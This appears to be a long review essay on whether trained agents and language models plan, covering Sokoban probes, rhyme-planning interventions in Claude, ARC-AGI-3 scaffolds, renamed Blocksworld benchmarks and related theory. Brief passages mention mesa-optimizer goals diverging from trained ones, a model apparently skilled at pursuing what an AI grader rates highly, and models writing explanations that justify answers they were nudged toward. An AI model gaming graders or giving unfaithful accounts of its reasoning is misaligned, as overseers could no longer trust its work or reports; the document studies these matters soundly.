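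The network's goal seems much less flexible than its routes. During training, its weights came to encode that routes lead to targets. If targets stopped earning reward, the network would presumably keep planning routes to them until further training changed this. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a "mesa-optimizer", a term from AI safety for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Such a goal can differ from the one that training rewarded. This network's goal leaves out the penalty for each step, which is a harmless difference.

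### Foraging agents: planning inferred without a map of the plan

In Sokoban, the whole board is visible and every push has a certain result. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a less predictable game, ForageWorld. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it on a 96 × 96 grid, and every episode has a new map. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food grows scarce where the agent eats, so it has to move on and come back later. The agent is a recurrent network that learned by model-free training.

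The researchers studied the agent as biologists study animals. At first it walked in widening loops around its starting point, rather like a lost desert ant. Later it went fairly directly back to food patches it had already found. A statistical model showed that it preferred patches where it had seen more food and which it had visited recently, and avoided those where it had met more predators. The agent therefore remembers useful things about places and acts on them, but it might still choose its direction afresh at each step. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) accept that it is hard to tell planning from moment-to-moment choices or a simple heuristic by behaviour alone.

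Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore put more weight on the network's activity. A simple decoder could use the network's current state to predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps later with better than chance accuracy. They call this a strong indicator of planning, which seems to overstate the evidence. An agent's current position and habits can help predict where it will be later. If it tends to return to its starting point, for example, a decoder could use this tendency even if the network represented no future position.

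The result is also harder to interpret because the researchers trained the network on an additional task, reporting its position relative to the start. Without this task, decoding fell to chance and the agent did worse in large arenas. Tracking position clearly helps the agent, but it isn't the same as planning a path.

The Sokoban evidence is better than the ForageWorld evidence mainly because it includes interventions. An equivalent test in ForageWorld would change the network's representation of a future destination without changing its current position or memories, then check whether the agent went to the new destination. The 2026 article suggests that planning may be a matter of degree, and that a network may do some of it alongside other computations. This is plausible, but it makes interventions more important, because a decoder doesn't show how much the agent relies on the decoded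 information.

### What the training alone would not have shown

One could have inferred minimal planning from DRC's training, but neither its training nor its code would have shown that the agent also works out routes before moving. The internal evidence for planning is more complete in DRC than in Leela's chess network, where researchers have found traces of particular future moves but not the procedure that produces them.

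Studying the network also helps to find the limits of its planning. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the 2024 network to larger boards and tried it on long zigzag levels. It solved levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, however much extra time it had. The later study suggests that this may be because long routes are hard to keep stable. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level.

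It is unclear how far these findings apply to other agents. DRC's design doesn't prescribe planning, but it makes this kind of planning easy to learn. Because the network stores its numbers by square and uses the same weights everywhere, it has to learn only once how to extend a route. In DeepMind's comparison, DRC solved 99 per cent of the easiest levels, while a recurrent network without this layout solved 74 per cent. Sokoban also has obvious places to start a route from both ends, which many tasks don't. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another type of network, a ResNet, and preliminary evidence in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

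The method is also limited because probes detect only what researchers think to look for. Bush and colleagues guessed correctly that the plan would consist of directions on squares. An agent that planned in another form, perhaps by first choosing an order for the boxes, might score badly on both probes. Failing to find a plan is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The study of the weights partly avoids this problem because the researchers inspected every channel by hand, but they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96.

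## Language models: from predicting words to training on whole tasks

The Sokoban agent got most of its reward from finishing levels, so its training favoured moves that helped only later. A language model, by contrast, is first trained to predict the next word of a text. (The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Given the text up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the word that actually came next more probable. To write, the trained model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

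There are two common arguments that such a system shouldn't be able to plan. One is that the correct answer in training is always the next word, so nothing seems to reward the model for preparing a later one. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, among those who argue that this kind of training doesn't favour planning. Butlin's claim about supervised learning leads to the same conclusion.

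The other argument is about the algorithm. The model passes every word through the same layers, so it can't spend longer on a hard decision. It also can't take back a word once it has written it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2024 argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system which takes constant time per word "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Dung's chatbot also can't continue a plan from one dialogue to the next, because it keeps nothing between them.

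The argument from training is mostly wrong. The argument from the algorithm is largely right about a bare language model that must answer immediately, but developers have since removed most of the limits that argument relies on.

### Learning to prepare for later words

When a transformer processes the twentieth word of a text, its attention heads can use the numbers it computed at the first nineteen. If a different computation at the twelfth word would have improved the prediction at the twentieth, training on that prediction also changes what the model does at the twelfth.

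Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, set this out mathematically. Let *L*ⱼ be the loss at position *j*, which is higher the less probable the model made the correct word. Imagine that each position *i* had its own copy of the model's parameters. In a text of *n* words, training would then adjust that copy to reduce

*L*ᵢ + *L*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *L*ₙ

The first term improves the prediction at position *i*, and the others reward computation at position *i* that helps with later predictions. In a real model, all positions share one set of parameters, so training adds up the changes from every position. The sum looks rather like the undiscounted total reward of an episode.

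Next-word training can therefore reward preparation, but the model might not need to prepare much. Wu and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one word because it will help later, even though it doesn't help with the next word. In "breadcrumbs", what the model computes for the next word also happens to be useful later. To tell them apart, they trained "myopic" models with all the later terms removed. A myopic model can still read its earlier computations, but training never rewards it for preparing them for later use. If it does much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter.

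They first built a task in which preparation should help. The model sees a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one. With probability *p*, it instead has to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten numbers. A small network can do this if it computes each sine when the number arrives, but computing all ten at the last moment is much harder. With *p* at 0.01, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.096 and the myopic one 1.10, while always answering zero gives 1.26. Probes confirmed that the ordinary model computed each sine in advance, even though each had about a 90 per cent chance (0.99^10) of never being needed.

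This is a stronger counterexample to Butlin's claim than the chess network, whose training labels already contained the long-term value of each move. Here, computing a sine early is useful only because a later answer depends on it. But training rewarded the model for preparing a computation, whereas Butlin's claim is about actions that lead to better situations. During next-word training, as during AlexNet's training, the model's outputs don't affect which inputs it receives next.

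In ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Ordinary training gave a loss of 3.28 and myopic training 3.40, compared with 5.33 for a model that could see only the current word. Without the incentive to prepare, the model therefore lost about 6 per cent of the benefit of seeing the earlier text. The myopic model was even slightly better at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next word, but it fell behind later. In further experiments with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as the models got larger. Current models are much larger, so the trend is probably a better guide to them than the GPT-2 figure.

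*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) disputes that pre-caching explains look-ahead in larger models. The study used a linear predictor to forecast upcoming words from the internal activity of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and then checked which features the predictor relied on. A feature is a component of this activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The more pre-cached a feature was, the less it tended to contribute to the predictions. The paper takes this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than planning. That may well be true of average text, but a linear predictor mainly picks up features that directly indicate a later word, and could miss a partial result that the model still has to combine with something else.

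Averages over ordinary text may also hide what happens when a task requires foresight. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before its first output carried about each later output. With text generated from a formal grammar, the computation mostly carried information about the next few symbols, but when the task was to find a path through a graph, it also carried a lot about later steps, even in a model trained only to predict the next one.

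### A puzzle that defeats next-word training

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a path-finding task that models fail to learn from next-word training. In this "path-star" task, several arms lead out from a start node. The model receives a list of connections, the start and the goal, and must write the path between them. If the arms are 7→2→9→4 and 7→5→1→8 and the goal is 4, the answer is 7, 2, 9, 4. Only the choice between 2 and 5 takes foresight, and the model could get it right by tracing the arm back from 4 to 9 to 2. After that, each step has only one possible continuation.

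In training, the model sees the correct earlier steps before it predicts each new one, a method called teacher forcing. To predict 9, it only has to look up what comes after 2. It learns this shortcut quickly, and then it needs the goal only for the first step. Predicting the later steps might have taught it to trace an arm, but the shortcut makes tracing unnecessary. It therefore never learns to make the first choice and has to guess, which works half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five.

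Other ways of training on the same task do better. One is to hide the correct earlier steps, so the model has to work out the whole path itself, though *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that this didn't work consistently. Writing the path backwards also helps, but only because each node has a single connection leading back towards the start, which removes the need to plan. In *The Factorization Curse*, a model that learned to fill in arbitrary missing parts of the sequence solved the task 100 per cent of the time, while two other training methods reached about 50 per cent.

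This objection is better than the claim that next-word training never rewards foresight. Training does reward looking ahead here, because the first step has a correct label that only a model that looks ahead can reliably predict. But the model learns a shortcut before it learns to look ahead. It is unclear how often this happens outside the puzzle. The path-star task consists of arbitrary numbers with no hints about which arm is right, whereas ordinary text usually contains partial clues and many easier examples of the same problem.

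Writers of ordinary text also often plan ahead. A poet may settle on "rabbit" as a rhyme and then write "like a starving" to lead up to it. A model that guesses the rhyme early can more accurately predict each word leading up to it.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, looked for this kind of anticipation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how it produced the rhyme, they built a second network that imitates the model's internal computation using features that are easier for people to interpret. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise,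 waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

They then changed these features in the model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to write a different line, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, because a comparison could lead to the word "rabbit". Injecting a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", could make the line end in "green". In this couplet, the injection had an effect only at the line break, not at any of the later words tested.

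In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected the feature for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. One line they list as a success ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature seems to carry some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so either the method misses some plans or the model doesn't always make one.

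This is close to the experiment that would help settle the debate about Leela's chess network. When the researchers replaced one planned outcome with another, the model changed the steps leading up to it. The rhyme isn't just a breadcrumb either, because "rabbit" is hardly needed to predict "His", the first word after the line break.

Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in a model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a much simpler method. For example, they took a model's average internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted its average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added 1.5 times this difference to the model's activity at a single position near the end of a new first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then rhymed with "pain"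 about as often as an unaltered model produces any rhyme. The exceptions were some of the models that were worst at rhyming.

The change might have affected only the last word, so they also checked whether the rest of the line led up to it. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to complete what was left. Even without the first line, all the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written after the intervention led up to the new rhyme about as well. The method also worked on questions, where steering a model from "eye" to "heart" made it more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun.

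The effects were weaker in small models and stronger in models trained further to follow instructions. But Maar and colleagues could strongly change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in only two models and their variants. In the others, they had to intervene on the last word of the first line. This may simply change which word the model rhymes with, so it is less direct evidence of a stored plan than the Claude result. Even so, the earlier words of the second line changed to suit the new rhyme.

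The model represents a future outcome and chooses intermediate words to reach it, which goes beyond a learned habit. Claude also has more than one candidate outcome ready. This is at most a simple form of decision-time planning, because none of these experiments shows a model predicting where different opening words would lead and comparing the results. The planning horizon is only one line of verse, but the training argument would have ruled out even that much planning.

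### Getting around the fixed computation per word

The number of layers limits what a language model can work out before it writes each word. A result from the last layer can't go back to the first during the same pass through the layers. But if the model writes the result down, it can use it in the next pass. A model that writes 1,000 words of reasoning before it answers gets 1,000 more passes. It can't delete a plan it has written, but that hardly matters because it can find a flaw in the plan and write a better one.

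Kambhampati's argument therefore applies to a model "on its own" that has to answer immediately, but not to one that can decide how much to write first. Maar and colleagues call planning "implicit" when the plan exists only in the model's internal activity and "explicit" when the model writes it out.

An explicit plan is easy to read, but it may not determine the action. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations to justify those answers. The answer was presumably largely fixed before the explanation began. To show that a model plans in writing, researchers need to check whether its behaviour depends on what it wrote.

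A dispute over a set of puzzle games provided a rough version of this check. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark, which gives an AI agent unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent has to explore to work out the goal and how the game responds. At each step it receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people new to the game. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51 per cent. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent.

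This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the result to the scaffold, the software that connects the model to the games. The standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the system summarise long histories instead of cutting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

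Later models also did much better with these settings. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on games it hasn't published (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a score of 100 per cent in ARC Prize's *Results*, reached with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, gives a lower score for the standard setup.

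| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These comparisons support Dung's inference about the chatbot, since taking away a system's memory of its earlier thinking does restrict what it can do over many steps. But the premise that the system lacks this memory no longer holds, because developers now provide it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, when a long session in the coding tool Codex no longer fits into the text the model can process at once, the model can keep notes and search earlier parts of the session for anything the notes left out.

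It is less clear which part of the memory helps. The adapted setup preserves facts about the game as well as plans, and an agent that remembered only the rules would also do better. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard setup. With effort set to "none", there is presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from a better record of the game. A more precise test would change one step of a saved plan, leave the facts alone and see whether the agent carried out the altered step.

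Other evidence that Astra plans in these games is quite good. In the standard setup, it wrote itself notes in shorthand, including ordered steps such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a moving part by its colour. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Trial and error in the game would use up actions, so Astra probably worked out much of each solution beforehand. It could also have learned good habits from similar puzzles in training, but the notes listing future steps make it less likely that this explains the whole result.

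When Astra could also run its own code, it wrote planning programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. This evidence is about as clear as that from AlphaGo, because anyone can read the code and check whether the agent followed its output. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of systems that rely on neural networks alone, welcomes Astra's use of symbolic world models but is unsure how robust the ability is. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most situations outside a benchmark.

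### Does the model plan, or the whole system?

A scaffold can supply much of the method too. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with Schema, although the researchers reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. With the same parameters, the model had scored 13.3 per cent in ARC Prize's scaffold and 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's.

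Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) would say that the question "Is GPT-5.6 Sol good at planning?" is incomplete. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that whether a system is an agent depends on choices the observer has to make first. One is where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person uses a stick, which may belong to the person or to the world the person is exploring, depending on the activity. The observer also has to decide what counts as causing an action, pursuing a goal and adapting to experience.

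The argument is about agency in general, but its point about boundaries also applies to planning. If the boundary encloses only the language model, its notes are part of the environment, and it plans afresh each time it reads them. If the boundary also includes the notes and the software that stores them, a single plan can extend over hundreds of actions. The choice of boundary also affects whether the system adapts. The model's parameters stay the same throughout a game, so in one sense it never learns, but the model together with its notes clearly does. Dung partly allows for this, since the judgement that language models can't act on the world themselves applies only to models without additions.

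Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, though they suggest that some principle, such as predictive power, might guide them. In practice, anyone predicting what an AI product will do has to include its scaffold, just as I-beams and bolts can be judged as a bridge only once they are assembled.

The bare model's performance is a poor guide to some other questions, such as whether it is safe to release the model's parameters, because somebody else may build a better scaffold. Judging whether release is safe calls for testing the model in the best scaffolds available.

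However, scaffolds don't account for all the differences in score. In the same standard setup, on the same unpublished games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent, so that difference must come from the models. It also matters whether people or the model came up with the method. With Schema, people decided that the system should write down the rules and plan with them, whereas Astra came up with its route-finding programs itself. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he accepts general settings that are open to every user but rules out scaffolds custom-made for the benchmark. His rule is sensible for comparing models, though a custom-made scaffold can still show what a model is capable of.

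### Reinforcement learning on whole tasks

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, which removes what was left of the training argument. Suppose a model has to repair a program. It reads files, runs tests, edits the code and receives a reward only if the final version works. Its action at each step affects what it sees at the next, as Butlin's account of agency requires. Reading the right file brings no reward by itself, but it can make the later reward much more likely. In the MONA study, Gemini 1.5 Flash learned this kind of preparation through ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with only two steps.

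Training on whole tasks can also teach a model to use its own notes. OpenAI says that it trains its models to reason privately before they reply or use a tool, and that the reasoning stays in the conversation afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol may have done so badly when the standard scaffold deleted its reasoning partly because it had learned to rely on that reasoning.

By Dung's standard, a model that has learned from delayed rewards in this way very probably has minimal planning. How far ahead training encourages it to look depends on how long the tasks are, what discount applies and whether a grader also scores the intermediate steps, as with MONA. It also depends on whether the model completes the long tasks often enough to learn from their final rewards.

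Companies disclose little of this. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra credits advances in reinforcement learning and mentions "targeted training for professional environments", but doesn't give the length of the training tasks, the discount or the rules for assigning reward. Marcus complains that outsiders don't know much about how the system works. Some people try to guess the training from the behaviour. Mowshowitz, for example, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. That might result from training with AI graders, but it is weak evidence, and inferring planning from it would again rely on behaviour.

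Outsiders can learn more from open models. Maar and colleagues could compare versions before and after instruction training because they had access to both. Researchers could run the same tests on an open model before and after reinforcement learning on long tasks. They would need tasks longer than a couplet and a way to read plans held partly in the model's notes and partly in its internal activity. The share held in internal activity may be growing, since OpenAI reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor.

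## Blocksworld with the names changed: planning or recall

A language model's training text contains thousands of itineraries, wedding schedules and puzzle solutions. A model that writes a good wedding schedule may have worked out what has to happen before what, or it may have adapted a schedule it had seen. The games in ARC-AGI-3 avoid this ambiguity because they are new. An easier method is to take an old problem and change all the names. The rules stay the same, so a system that works from them should do about as well as before, but one that remembers solutions may no longer recognise the problem.

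### Four actions and a table of blocks

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built *PlanBench*, a set of tests for language models that uses this method. They argue that success on common-sense tasks doesn't show whether a model is planning or retrieving what it knows. They therefore chose problems like those in the International Planning Competition, where programs called classical planners search for a sequence of actions leading from a start to a goal. Each problem has exact rules for when an action is possible and what it changes, so another program can check any proposed plan step by step.

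The main example is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it from one. A block must have nothing on top of it before the hand can take it or stack another block on it.

In one PlanBench problem, a yellow block is on an orange one and a red block is on a blue one. The goal is to get the orange block onto the red one.

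| Step | GPT-4's plan | Reference plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack yellow from orange | unstack yellow from orange |
| 2 | put down yellow | put down yellow |
| 3 | unstack red from blue | pick up orange |
| 4 | put down red | stack orange on red |
| 5 | pick up orange | |
| 6 | stack orange on red | |

The hand can't take orange until yellow is out of the way, so both plans start by moving yellow to the table. Blue isn't part of the goal, so red can stay where it is, and two more actions are enough. GPT-4 also moved red to the table, which was legal but unnecessary. Its plan counted as a success because any plan that works passes this test.

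GPT-4's extra steps match a simple recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This recipe solves any solvable Blocksworld problem in at most four actions per block, without comparing different sequences of actions. A model could therefore produce a correct plan without searching for it or remembering the particular problem.

PlanBench also has versions of Blocksworld with the names changed. "Mystery Blocksworld" uses misleading ordinary words, and another version uses random strings, so "unstack yellow from orange" might become "k4 p9 m2". The prompt (the text a user gives the model) would then define k4 by the same conditions and effects as "unstack". A classical planner handles all the versions in the same way.

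### GPT-4 and o1 under new names

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. These are the results without a solved example in the prompt:

| System | Normal names | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% |

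Given one solved example, GPT-4 solved 4.3 per cent of the problems that used misleading words. A drop like this doesn't prove recall by itself, because people would presumably also find the renamed problems harder. They would have to keep looking up what each word means. The researchers therefore gave GPT-4 the translation back into normal Blocksworld terms, but it still solved only 10 per cent. Language models translate well, and GPT-4 could solve a third of the normal problems, so combining the two abilities should have closed much of the gap.

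Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that ordinary language models answer by "approximate retrieval", and that retrieval alone can't solve planning problems in a general and robust way. This was a reasonable conclusion for the models of the time.

OpenAI had trained o1 to reason in writing before it answers, and it did far better. It even solved 37.3 per cent of the problems with random strings, where earlier models had scored zero. The researchers now spoke of "approximate reasoning", but o1-preview solved only 23.6 per cent of 110 problems with normal names that needed at least 20 steps. When given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54, so it evidently didn't check its plans reliably.

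o1 cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward needed about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer. A follow-up by the same group, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), added scheduling problems and reached a similar conclusion. Pairing o1 with a program that checks its plans improved the results and guaranteed that any plan the pair returned was correct.

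### Newer models against competition winners

Newer models soon undermined the view that language models can't plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared several of them with three strong classical planners, and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models worked without tools, and each planner had 30 minutes per problem.

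| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner, 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were random. But its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the domain from its structure alone. It did so consistently in Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains, and never in the remaining four. Its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success under random names had depended on this recognition, its score should have fallen less in the domains it recognised.

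The written reasoning also shows that Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems by the same method, putting every block on the table first. This makes even a very long Blocksworld plan weak evidence of a long planning horizon. The model has to track the blocks' positions, but it can choose step 1 without working out step 200. Sokoban is a better test, because an early push can make a level unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems with normal names and 14 with random ones, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

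Gemini's lead over the planners also depends on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats. On the other six domains together, Gemini solved 156 problems with normal names and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Classical planners use far less computing power and remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan. But companies have released stronger models since these tests, including GPT-6 Astra, so the best current scores are probably higher.

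Despite these qualifications, the results are good evidence of decision-time planning. To write a long, valid plan under random names, a model has to apply rules it has just read and keep track of their effects. In a domain like Sokoban, it also has to predict which moves would make the level unsolvable and avoid them.

### Does reasoning collapse at eight disks?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported study by Apple, came out between o1 and these newer models. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

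The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which was around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people under restrictions, even when the solution had only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. That would suggest the models were relying on recall.

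Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and makes three main objections. One is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat for three cannot get more than five pairs of people across under the rules, but the study counted every such failure against the models. Another is that models sometimes cut long answers short on purpose, and their output stated this. Finally, when Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in a small number of trials.

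The objection about unsolvable puzzles is clearly right. The objection about length explains less of the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could use up to 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before this limit, and thinks it happened because the models wrongly estimated how much they could write. The correct programs are weak evidence of planning, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models may have reproduced the solution from their training data.

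In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether solution length explains the failures on the Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle needs.

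The Tower of Hanoi needs especially little planning, because each move follows from a simple rule once the player knows the algorithm. Even a low error rate per move can look like a collapse as the puzzle gets longer. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the puzzle with five disks in 73 per cent of attempts, with eight disks in 8 per cent, and with ten disks almost never. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. But much of the failure may have come from carrying out a long plan rather than finding one. Later models are better at this, since the strongest ones in Corrêa's tests wrote valid plans of several hundred steps.

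### A machine with every answer stored

A system could in principle solve any number of problems by retrieving stored answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) used this possibility to argue against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block imagines programmers listing every possible one-hour conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, a simple machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. The machine could hold a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every answer beforehand.

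The obvious reply is that nobody could build it. Block quotes an estimate of about 10^30 grammatical 20-word English sentences, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

The same calculation shows which Blocksworld tests a system could pass using a stored table of plans. Five blocks can stand on a table in 501 arrangements, which gives about 250,000 pairs of start and goal, and a phone could store a plan for each. With 20 blocks there are about 3 × 10^20 arrangements. Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477 blocks, which can form more than 10^1000 single towers. A complete table could therefore cover PlanBench's 600 small problems, but not these larger ones.

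Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. Someone could change the definition to require sensible responses without an explosion in the resources needed. Block points out that they would then be accepting that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the system, which was the point of the example. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence. That seems hard to maintain for an hour-long conversation, since Block stipulates that every response in it is sensible.

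The concession doesn't matter when we judge whether real systems plan. We know that their memory is limited, so success on enough different problems shows that they compute their answers in some way. But the size argument doesn't show that they do so by planning, because the recipe for Blocksworld is only a few lines long and handles any number of blocks without comparing possible futures.

### Recovering a world model from choices

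A theorem from Google DeepMind goes further than the size argument in one respect, because it shows what a sufficiently competent agent must know. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, which may involve chance. The agent can see the whole state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made up of at most *n* subgoals in a given order, where *n* is the maximum depth of the goals. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as "do this sequence or that one".

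The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to this depth, it must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

This bounds the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result. If the best possible chance of success is 80 per cent and δ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

A tester can work out from such an agent's choices how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Suppose a robot can open a stuck door by pushing it, which works 70 per cent of the time, but the tester doesn't know this figure. The tester gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can push first and then open the door at most *k* times in the next ten attempts, or wave first and then open it more than *k* times in the next ten. It has to make all ten attempts either way, so its first action shows which result it treats as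 more likely.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | wave |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | wave |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | push |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | push |

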